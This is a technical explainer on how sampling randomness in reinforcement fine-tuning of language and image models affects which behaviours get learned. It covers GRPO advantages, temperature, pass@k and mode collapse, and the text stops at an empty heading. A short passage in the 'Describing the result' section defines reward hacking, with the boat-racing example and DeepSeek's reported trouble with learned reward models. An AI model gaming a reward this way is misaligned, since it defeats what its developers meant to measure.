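# How exploration noise during reinforcement fine-tuning shapes which behaviors get reinforced

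## What is exploration noise, and where does it enter training?

Reinforcement fine-tuning adjusts a generative model after its main training. The model produces outputs, a scoring rule or a second model gives each output a number (the reward), and training changes the model's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method to improve language models at mathematics and programming, and to make image generators follow their prompts more closely. Unlike supervised training, where a person or a dataset supplies the right answers, reinforcement fine-tuning uses examples that the model produces itself, so an answer it never produces during training cannot be rewarded.

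Exploration noise is any randomness in generating training outputs that makes a model try different behaviors for the same prompt. Without it, the model would give the same output every time, and the training program would have nothing to compare. In a language model, the noise comes mainly from drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities. In an image generator, it comes from the random static that every picture starts as, and often from fresh noise added at each step of removing that static.

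### One training step

The training loop is easiest to follow in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and many other developers have since adopted. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over the next action. For a language model, an action is one token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

A step begins with a prompt, for instance a mathematics problem whose answer the developers know. The policy writes several complete answers, and because it samples at random they usually differ. Each complete answer is a rollout, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a group. A checker scores them, typically with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then computes each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

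advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of rollouts. Software that divides by one fewer gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

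In the last step, the program updates the policy by raising the probability of the tokens in the correct rollout and lowering the probability of those in the other three. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any pointless detour in the correct rollout. To keep one batch from moving the policy too far, GRPO tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when it was sampled. A token stops contributing to the update once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage pushes it.

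A KL penalty also helps limit how much the policy changes. This term in the training objective grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates it for each token as ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The expression is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The penalty's weight varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 0.001 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and some recent experiments omit the penalty.

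DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates. Each update used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions. Over the course of training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, a correct rollout in a group with a fraction p correct has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). A lone success among 16 rollouts therefore has an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success in a group that is half correct. Rare outcomes within a group are the most strongly reinforced or discouraged, so a single lucky rollout can have a large effect on the update.

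The other consequence is that the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. If all 16 rollouts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the group's reward spread (the standard deviation of its rewards) is zero. *RePO* (2025) associates this with prompts that are too easy or too hard, and with policies whose outputs have become too alike. Only the last cause is a matter of exploration noise, though more varied sampling can sometimes produce a right answer to a hard prompt. Varied outputs don't guarantee a nonzero reward spread, since 16 different wrong proofs all get the same reward.

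### Temperature and entropy

A language model does not output words directly. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, treat sampling from these probabilities as the most basic form of exploration. With z(v) for the logit of token v, the formula is

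p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(u) / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens u, and T is the temperature. Suppose that only three tokens are possible and their logits are 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising T to 2 flattens them to 51%, 31% and 19%, and lowering it to 0.5 sharpens them to 87%, 12% and 2%. As T approaches zero the model picks the top token every time. At no temperature does the second token overtake the first.

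Entropy measures this randomness. It is the sum of −p log p over all tokens, so it is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In the example, entropy is 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2; the maximum for three tokens is 1.10. Training tends to lower entropy, and researchers call a rapid drop entropy collapse.

### How an image generator takes actions

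The "next action" is less obvious for a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise in stages. In its original training, developers gradually add random static to real images, and a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the program starts from pure static (a grid of independent Gaussian random numbers) and runs the network over it many times, removing a little of the static with each pass. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image called a latent. The early passes settle the overall layout, and the later ones refine detail.

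Flow models also turn noise into an image, but the network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which each value in the image should change. In the most common version, the network trains on blends that lie on a straight line between a noise sample and an image, and it learns the direction of that line. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocities in a limited number of steps.

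*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduces denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats denoising as a series of decisions. The state at each step consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, cleaner image. The policy is a Gaussian distribution centered on the network's prediction, with a preset variance. The reward is zero until the last step, when a scorer judges the finished image.

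DDPO works with individual denoising steps mainly because each step is Gaussian, so its probability is easy to compute. The exact probability that a diffusion model produces a particular finished image can't be computed, because very many noisy paths could lead to it. DDPO instead raises or lowers the probability of the steps the model took, with each step weighted by the reward for the final image.

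In the same year, *DPOK* (2023), by Fan and colleagues, also applied policy gradients to text-to-image diffusion. It added a KL penalty out of concern that a model trained on reward alone would overfit to the reward and lose some of its original skill. Later papers usually credit DDPO and DPOK with the idea of treating denoising as a decision process, but Black and colleagues acknowledge earlier work. Fan and Lee had already trained diffusion models with a policy gradient, though only to match a dataset more closely, and Bachman and Precup had described data generation as sequential decision-making in 2015.

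GRPO needs little change to train image generators. The program generates a group of images for one prompt, scores them, computes advantages by the same formula and applies each image's advantage to all of its denoising steps. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, object that this gives the steps that fix the composition the same credit as those that refine the texture. Similarly, a pointless detour in a correct proof gets the same credit as the useful steps.

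Image generators differ from language models in where their randomness comes from. When a language model chooses a token, the token is added to the text so far, which fully determines the next situation. All the randomness is therefore in the policy, where training can change it. In an image generator, some of the randomness comes from outside the policy, because the model is given a random sample of static to start from. Training can change what the model does with that static, but not how likely each sample is.

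This matters most for flow models, which normally use ODE sampling, a deterministic process in which the starting noise alone determines the image. Images in a group still differ because each starts from different noise, but the individual steps add no randomness. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, argued that this makes the model explore too little and that the step probabilities GRPO needs take a lot of computation. They switched to SDE sampling, which adds fresh random noise at the denoising steps, using a conversion designed to keep the overall distribution of images the same at every stage.

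### The sources of randomness

Most exploration in current practice comes from token sampling, starting noise and step noise. Researchers have also added noise to the model itself or to its input.

| Source | What varies | When a new draw happens |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The next token | At every token |
| Starting noise | The static an image begins from | Once per image |
| Step noise | Each denoising update | At every noisy step, under SDE sampling |
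| Weight noise | The model's parameters | Usually once per batch, or per part of a group |
| Input noise | The numerical form of the prompt | Once per rollout |
| Arithmetic | Rounding in the computation | When server load or software changes |

With weight noise, the program adds small random numbers to the model's parameters and generates rollouts with the altered copy. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, keep the same altered copy for the whole rollout, so the same disturbance affects every token. Token sampling draws new randomness at each token, and Bai and colleagues argue that these small random choices can add up and spoil a long chain of reasoning. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, stress that altered weights can change which token ranks first, which temperature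 cannot do. However, GRPO learns from differences within a group of rollouts, and using one altered copy for the whole group shifts all its rollouts together. One of their methods therefore splits each group of 16 rollouts among four differently altered copies.

Input noise is a lighter intervention. In *Beyond Policy Rollouts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add one position to the end of the prompt and fill it with a randomly altered embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. They do this for four of the 16 rollouts in each group and generate the other 12 from the plain prompt.

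Arithmetic differs from the other sources because some of what people call noise here is not random. To save memory, developers can round a model's weights to 4 bits. In the experiments of *QeRL* (2025), this rounding flattened the token probabilities and raised entropy. The rounding errors are the same on every run, so they don't create variety by themselves, but they widen the distribution from which tokens are sampled. To add noise that varies, the QeRL method uses a small random vector that is redrawn during training.

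Rounding can also differ between runs by accident. In an analysis that Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines traced most unexplained variation in language model services to server load. A busier server processes more requests together, which changes the order of the arithmetic and sometimes the output. In training at ordinary temperatures, this effect is probably tiny compared with the deliberate sampling of tokens.

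### Noise in the reward and in the gradient

Two other kinds of noise enter the same training loop and are easy to confuse with exploration noise. The first, reward noise, is error in the scoring, which can give two equally good answers different scores. A program that compares a final number with the known answer produces little of it. Learned reward models and language models acting as judges produce more, and Yang and colleagues note that such judges can be biased by the order in which they see the answers. When DeepSeek prepared training data for its helpfulness reward model, it had a judge compare each pair of answers four times in random order and averaged the results.

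GRPO can magnify this error because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. Four rollouts scored 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 get the same advantages as four scored 1, 0, 0 and 0. Even if the first rollout's behavior isn't meaningfully different and its extra 0.01 is a random scoring error, the update reinforces it just as strongly.

Gradient noise is error in the direction of the update. Some is unavoidable because the program estimates the best direction from a limited number of prompts and rollouts. Exploration noise contributes to this error because a different set of rollouts would have given a different estimate. Some error also arises because training systems commonly use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to compute the update, and the two round numbers differently. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and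 colleagues, 2025) points out that the update then applies to a slightly different policy from the one that generated the rollouts, which biases the update. The paper attributes this to BF16, a popular 16-bit number format with 7 fraction bits, and recommends FP16, which has 10.

*Relax* (2026) reports that, on one 4-billion-parameter model, the change cut the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities from 0.0122 to 0.0016. Rewards rose sooner with the change but ended at about the same level as without it. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes another fix, which keeps BF16 but moves a few sensitive operations to higher precision, and reports that the resulting agreement was good enough for stable training. These fixes make the update more faithful to the rollouts, but they are not meant to make the model try anything new.

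Exploration through weight noise or input noise deliberately creates a mismatch, because an altered model writes the rollouts and the training program updates the unaltered one. Bai and colleagues correct for this by weighting tokens according to how likely each version was to produce them, and they cap these token weights. *Beyond Policy Rollouts* makes no such correction and only shrinks the advantages of the disturbed rollouts. More exploration of this kind makes the gradient somewhat less accurate.

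### Describing the result

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four sampled answers is correct, the estimate is 0.25 for pass@1 and 0.5 for pass@2. Bai and colleagues sample 300 answers per problem and go up to k = 256. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves a problem, while pass@k at large k shows whether it can solve the problem at all. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k if it makes the model produce common solutions more reliably but stop producing rare ones.

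Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few types even though others would be acceptable, such as when every request for a dog yields the same breed in the same pose. It differs from entropy collapse, which concerns token choices, because a language model can keep varying its wording while solving every problem by the same method.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving, or at the expense of, what the reward was meant to measure. Yang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for collecting items, and repeatedly circled a small area to collect them instead of finishing the race. For image generators, Flow-GRPO counts a rising score as reward hacking when image quality or diversity falls, so some cases of mode collapse are also reward hacking. DeepSeek relied on rule-based checks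 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because it had found that learned reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

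## Which behaviors can a model discover by sampling?

Training can reinforce a behavior directly only if the behavior turns up in a rollout. Suppose a model has probability p of showing some behavior on a given prompt, such as solving an equation by substitution. One rollout misses it with probability 1 − p, and G independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that at least one rollout in the group shows it is therefore

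1 − (1 − p)^G

| Probability p | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

If a model produces a behavior with probability p in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in G rollouts is close to G × p when that product is much smaller than 1. A 50% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 0.7/p rollouts, or roughly 700 when p is 0.001.

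DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 updates with 32 questions each, or about 333,000 groups of 16 responses. A habit with probability 0.001 on every question would appear in about 5,300 of those groups, and even a one-in-a-million habit would appear in about five. The solution to one particular hard problem has far fewer opportunities to appear, because that problem is sampled only occasionally.

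Long solutions are harder to find because every step has to be right. The survey by Yang and colleagues notes that the probability of sampling a correct solution decays exponentially with the length of the reasoning chain. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five independent steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%, and a group of 16 samples contains at least one correct solution about 4% of the time. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, these probabilities rise to 17% and 95%.

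### What one success is worth

When only one of G rollouts succeeds, its advantage simplifies to √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Each failure in the group of 16 gets an advantage of only about −0.26.

A model learns nothing from a group of samples that all receive the same reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this affects the hardest problems most. The model therefore can't learn from the problems that would extend its abilities.

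Training therefore reinforces a sampled behavior only if it succeeds in a group where another rollout fails. If one rollout solves the equation by substitution and the other 15 solve it some other way, all 16 get the same reward and substitution is not reinforced.

One such success usually isn't enough either. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes are needed in a small puzzle world in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit, and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, switching to the hammer is the better choice.

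The researchers wrote all the training data, 9 million games, and trained small language models on it from scratch, so they could set how often a model would try the hammer at the right moment before reinforcement learning began. When the data showed the switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and reinforcement learning cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. Using the key usually wins, so the updates kept reinforcing it.

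The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch to the hammer and win, computed before each run, predicted the outcome well across 400 runs. The chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. The 1-in-232 switch became learnable with four to eight times the training budget, and 15 of 20 runs learned it, compared with a predicted 15.1.

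The figure of 35 shouldn't be applied to large models. The models tested had at most 85 million parameters, and changing the learning rate, optimizer or model size moved the threshold. The version of GRPO used also didn't divide by the standard deviation, so lone successes didn't get the √(G − 1) boost. More generally, whether a behavior was too rare to discover depended on the budget, and the odds of discovering it changed gradually as the budget changed.

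### Behaviors that never appear in the samples

A behavior that is absent from every rollout can still become more likely, because an update changes weights that many behaviors share. In the puzzle world, most runs learned the switch for all nine tested pairs of obstacle and tool or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none, 53 learned all nine, and 19 learned some but not all. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails, which had succeeded elsewhere.

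Wang and colleagues showed something similar with models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They invented four algebra systems, trained models with GRPO on single operations only, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. Among the chained problems that the untrained models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which they define as success on at least one attempt in eight. Average success on these was about 60%. Training had made each step more reliable, which raised the product of the steps' success probabilities. Some models, especially Llama and Gemma, also got worse at some operations they had already mastered.

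A reward that gives partial credit can also help, because two failed attempts can get different rewards and the model can improve before it has ever fully succeeded. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a dense and correct reward can teach behaviors that had negligible probability under the original model. Most training on mathematics lacks this benefit because it scores attempts only as right or wrong.

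### Does training add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Some think reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) more reliable at giving answers it could already give, while others think it can add abilities the base model lacked. Nearly all the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which means training on problems whose answers a program can check.

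Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images, measuring pass@k with up to 1,024 samples per problem. Both versions got the same prompts without worked examples, a temperature of 0.6 and up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

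The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then passed them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

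In one GRPO run, the share of held-out problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3% over 450 steps, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In a comparison of six training algorithms on the same problems, however, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256.

A made-up case with two problems shows how pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves the first problem 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26%, and its average pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@256 drops to 61%. Wang and colleagues, who take the other side of the dispute, explain the falling curves in the same way.

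The discovery formula suggests why the model might get worse at the second problem. Yue and colleagues trained with 8 rollouts per prompt. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, only 3% of groups of 8 will contain a success, so training rarely reinforces the solution directly, while updates for other problems keep changing the weights.

Several papers from late 2026 reproduce some of these findings. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model, always picking the likeliest token, solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each.

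*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model by generating text from the base model and substituting the trained model's token only at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differed. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training and gave a higher pass@256 than the trained model. Most of the benefit seems to come from a small number of token choices, and some of the loss of variety during training was not necessary to get it.

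### Large k and lucky guesses

Pass@k at large k is an odd measure of ability because, with enough samples, a program typing random tokens would solve every problem, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They respond that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. But any cutoff is a choice, and part of the dispute is about where to put it.

Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond the base model if the model fails all 128 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly do that. The base model solves their five-step example 0.24% of the time, so it would usually fail all 128 attempts. Yet it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, so it could already solve the problem by Yue and colleagues' standard. Both descriptions are accurate, but going from 0.24% to 17% is effectively a new ability for someone who can make only a few attempts.

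Guessing is a more serious worry. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly, but they can still reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Counting these answers as correct probably favors base models at large k, because their final answers vary more.

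Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses in two ways. They included programming tasks, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely, and found the same crossing curves. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest mathematics problems, those with a success rate above zero but below 5%. On the grade-school set GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 hard problems had at least one properly reasoned solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes get right without reasoning. Of the hard problems that remained, 5 of 6 had at least one properly reasoned solution from the base model, with a seventh left out as ambiguous, compared with 4 of 6 for the trained model. The programming results are better evidence because the AIME check covers so few problems.

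Luck can also make training look more effective than it is. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from, taking eight samples per problem. Yang then checked, by resampling or reading the solutions, 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and found that only 3.5% were real gains.

Yang also separates a lack of ability from running out of tokens. Every test caps the number of tokens, and an unfinished answer scores zero. With caps of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished within the cap. Given 64,000 tokens, the starting models closed most or all of the gap on the problems where training had helped the model finish. Problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times added at most 2.1 points to the score on any of four test sets. The starting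 model might have solved some of these with more attempts, so the gain from problems that were out of its reach may be even smaller.

### Does longer training change the answer?

Yue and colleagues trained for at most 450 steps in their own experiments, so new abilities might have appeared with longer training. ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the main attempt to test this. ProRL argues that long, carefully controlled training does extend what a model can solve, especially in areas its earlier training did not cover well. The recipe starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and uses GRPO with several measures against entropy collapse, including a KL penalty whose reference model is replaced from time to time. ProRL v2 trained for 3,000 steps.

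*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a large-k test of ProRL by a team that included four ProRL authors. The team drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question, depending on the benchmark, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. ProRL v2 solved 48 questions that its base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Some of these results would change by chance if the test were repeated, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

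Results varied widely by task. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL got 96% right in one attempt and the base model got 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL led 28% to 4% on the first attempt but trailed 30% to 40% after 1,024. On three other tasks, including a second graph-coloring set, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of samples tested. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL paper's argument, but so were 113 of the 175 losses.

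In a separate run of up to 300 steps with another algorithm, Wu and colleagues saw temporary gains. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 70% to 73% partway through and ended at 67%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, by contrast, a run that seemed to have leveled off at 30.0% accuracy reached 40.8% after another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The paper interprets this as a modest improvement in reasoning on top of better formatting. However, the gain is in accuracy, which can rise through sharpening alone.

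The strongest replies of 2026 study tasks other than single-answer mathematics. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that use tools over several rounds, where each result affects what the model does next. The trained model's lead over the base model grew as k increased, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. The paper attributes this to tasks that require a sequence of actions the base model can't put together by trying again.

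*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the answer depends on what the base model can do. If the model sometimes samples a full solution within a practical budget, training amplifies it. If the model can carry out the separate steps but never samples a full solution, the difficulty lies in combining them. If it can't carry out the steps, it has to acquire them first. Qu tested this scheme on synthetic tasks with three small models, so it is more of a proposal than an established result. It fits the evidence above fairly well. The mathematics benchmarks of Yue and colleagues mostly belong to the first case, and the algebra chains of Wang and colleagues to the second.

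### More noise, more rollouts or a different start

A developer who wants a model to find a rare behavior can make sampling more random, take more samples, or change the model or the prompts so that the behavior is less rare. In the discovery formula, taking more samples raises G without changing p. Making sampling more random changes p but doesn't always raise it. Using a better starting model or an easier prompt is meant to raise p directly.

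Most of the evidence on the base model's limits comes from comparing models before and after training, without deliberately varying the sampling settings. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is one exception.

| Experiment | Lever | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, main result | None | Base and trained models |
| Yue and colleagues, follow-ups | Rollouts; starting model | 8 or 32 rollouts; learning from a teacher or reinforcement learning |
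| Wu and colleagues on ProRL | None | Base model and long-trained model |
| Liu and colleagues | Rollouts | 16 or 512 per prompt |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | Rollouts; starting model | Group size, number of groups, and how often the model already switched |
| Wang and colleagues | Prompts | Base models and models trained on single steps |
| Cai and colleagues | Starting model and prompts | Plain training or training with a few teacher solutions and selected problems |
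| Yang, own training run | Prompts | With or without help in setting up the problem |

None of these experiments varied the noise during training, so they don't show what more noise would have done. At test time, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

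Noise alone may not be enough. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that raising entropy doesn't guarantee that useful rare solutions get sampled, and that it often produces incoherent text instead. For example, suppose a solution needs an unusual first step with probability 1%, followed by 200 tokens that each have a 99.9% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake. Its total probability is about 0.8%. If extra noise triples the chance of the first step but lowers each later token's chance of avoiding a fatal mistake to 99%, the total falls to about 0.4%.

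Sampling more rollouts per prompt has a more dependable effect, though often a small one. When Yue and colleagues increased the number from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved slightly, even though the run was shorter. The base model still scored higher at large k. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) increased the number from 8 to 128. On one task the score rose from 0.17 to 0.65 at 64 rollouts and then fell to 0.55, and on another it rose from 0.53 to 0.64.

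Liu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ProRL, took the ProRL v2 model after its 3,000 steps and continued training with either 16 or 512 rollouts per prompt. With 16, its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 after 134 hours. With 512, it reached 62.6 after 98 hours and 63.0 after 174. The larger groups also wasted a smaller share of samples, because 62% came from groups with both right and wrong answers, up from 41%. The gains are small and measured in pass@1, so they don't show that the model got past its base model's limits.

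The paper also offers a reason why small groups might erase rare solutions. Probabilities must add up to one, so an update that raises the probability of sampled tokens can lower the probability of unsampled ones, even correct ones. For a token with probability p, the expected size of this effect is proportional to p²(1 − p)^N, where N is the number of samples, so it shrinks as N grows. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, no correct tokens lost probability when groups were very large. The theory covers only a single update and treats each answer as one token, whereas a full solution contains many.

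In the puzzle experiments, smaller groups did better when the total was fixed at 102,400 attempts. With groups of 4 or 16, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256. But the large groups covered only 400 problems, and the lock hadn't changed in most of them, so the hammer had few chances to win. Showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the figure to 10 of 10. Spreading attempts over many prompts seems to suit a general habit that could be rewarded on any of them. Larger groups make more sense for particular problems that a small group would almost always fail.

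The largest gains at high k came from changing the starting model. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions beat its base model at every k they plotted. Wu and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and problems for both. With 256 samples per question, the supervised model solved at least as many problems as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer on four.

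Cai and colleagues combined the two approaches. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of these, half of them solved only after more than 32 attempts and half not solved at all. After a short round of supervised training on the solutions, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and they repeated the cycle three times. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model failed all 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of choosing the problems. For one of the five models, plain reinforcement learning did better on two of the three benchmarks.

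The evidence for putting help in the prompt is weaker. In a small experiment, Yang took problems that an 8-billion-parameter model almost never solved and tried five ways of supplying their physical setup. The experiment did not show that training with this help beat plain training when the model was tested on new problems without help. Reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a correct solution to that problem, so there was little sign of the carry-over seen in the puzzle world.

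## Why does training settle on one behavior when several earn the same reward?

Many prompts have more than one good answer. A pair of equations can be solved by substitution or by elimination, and a request for a picture of a dog can be met with any breed. If a checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1, a model that always uses substitution earns the same average reward as one that alternates between the two methods. More generally, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model whose answers are all correct earns the maximum reward however it divides probability among them. The reward alone therefore can't explain why training settles on one answer.

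Training settles on one behavior partly through feedback, because updates raise the probability of common answers faster than that of rare ones. Chance also matters, since a small group of rollouts will usually contain one of several equally rewarded answers more often than the others. The training objective can also have an optimum that puts most of the probability on one behavior, especially when rewards differ slightly. Exploration noise can change the feedback and the role of chance, but not the optimum.

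### Common answers gain faster

The feedback is easiest to see in a simplified policy that treats each whole answer as a single option with its own logit. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, the expected change in an answer's logit is proportional to

p × (reward − mean reward)

where p is the answer's probability. The factor p appears because the model samples a common answer more often, so more rollouts push its logit.

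Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers 40% of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the mean reward is 0.6, so both correct answers are 0.4 above it. With a step size of 1, the first answer's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the second's by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the wrong answers share one logit, it falls by 0.24. The new probabilities are about 59%, 10% and 31%. Nearly all the gain goes to the first answer, which was 5 times as likely as the second and is now about 5.9 times as likely.

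The second correct answer soon starts to become less likely, even as accuracy rises. If training continues in small steps, the two correct answers have probabilities of about 89% and 6% when accuracy reaches 95%, and about 96% and 3% when it reaches 99%.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the same feedback for any pair of outcomes and concludes that mode collapse is built into maximizing expected reward and that better exploration only delays it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) extends the analysis to many correct answers. A correct answer gains if its share of the total correct probability is above the sum of the squares of all the correct answers' shares, and loses if it is below. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the sum is 0.345, so the top two gain at first and the third loses. The sum rises as training continues,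 and eventually only the correct answer that started with the largest share is left. Among wrong answers, the most common one falls fastest, so the remaining mistakes become more evenly spread.

Some analyses do not give this result. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) models training with the natural gradient, which corrects the gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. The correction removes the factor p, so both correct answers' logits rise by the same 0.4 and the lead stays at 5 to 1. *Rate or Fate?* also finds that the feedback disappears if a KL penalty ties each update to the policy just before it instead of to a fixed reference model. On this account, GRPO does not inherently favor the leading answer, and one correct answer can displace another only by chance.

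Real training matches neither model exactly. A language model has no separate logit for each complete answer, its answers share weights, and common optimizers rescale the gradient. Researchers therefore have to measure whether likely answers gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones.

### Does GRPO neglect unlikely correct answers?

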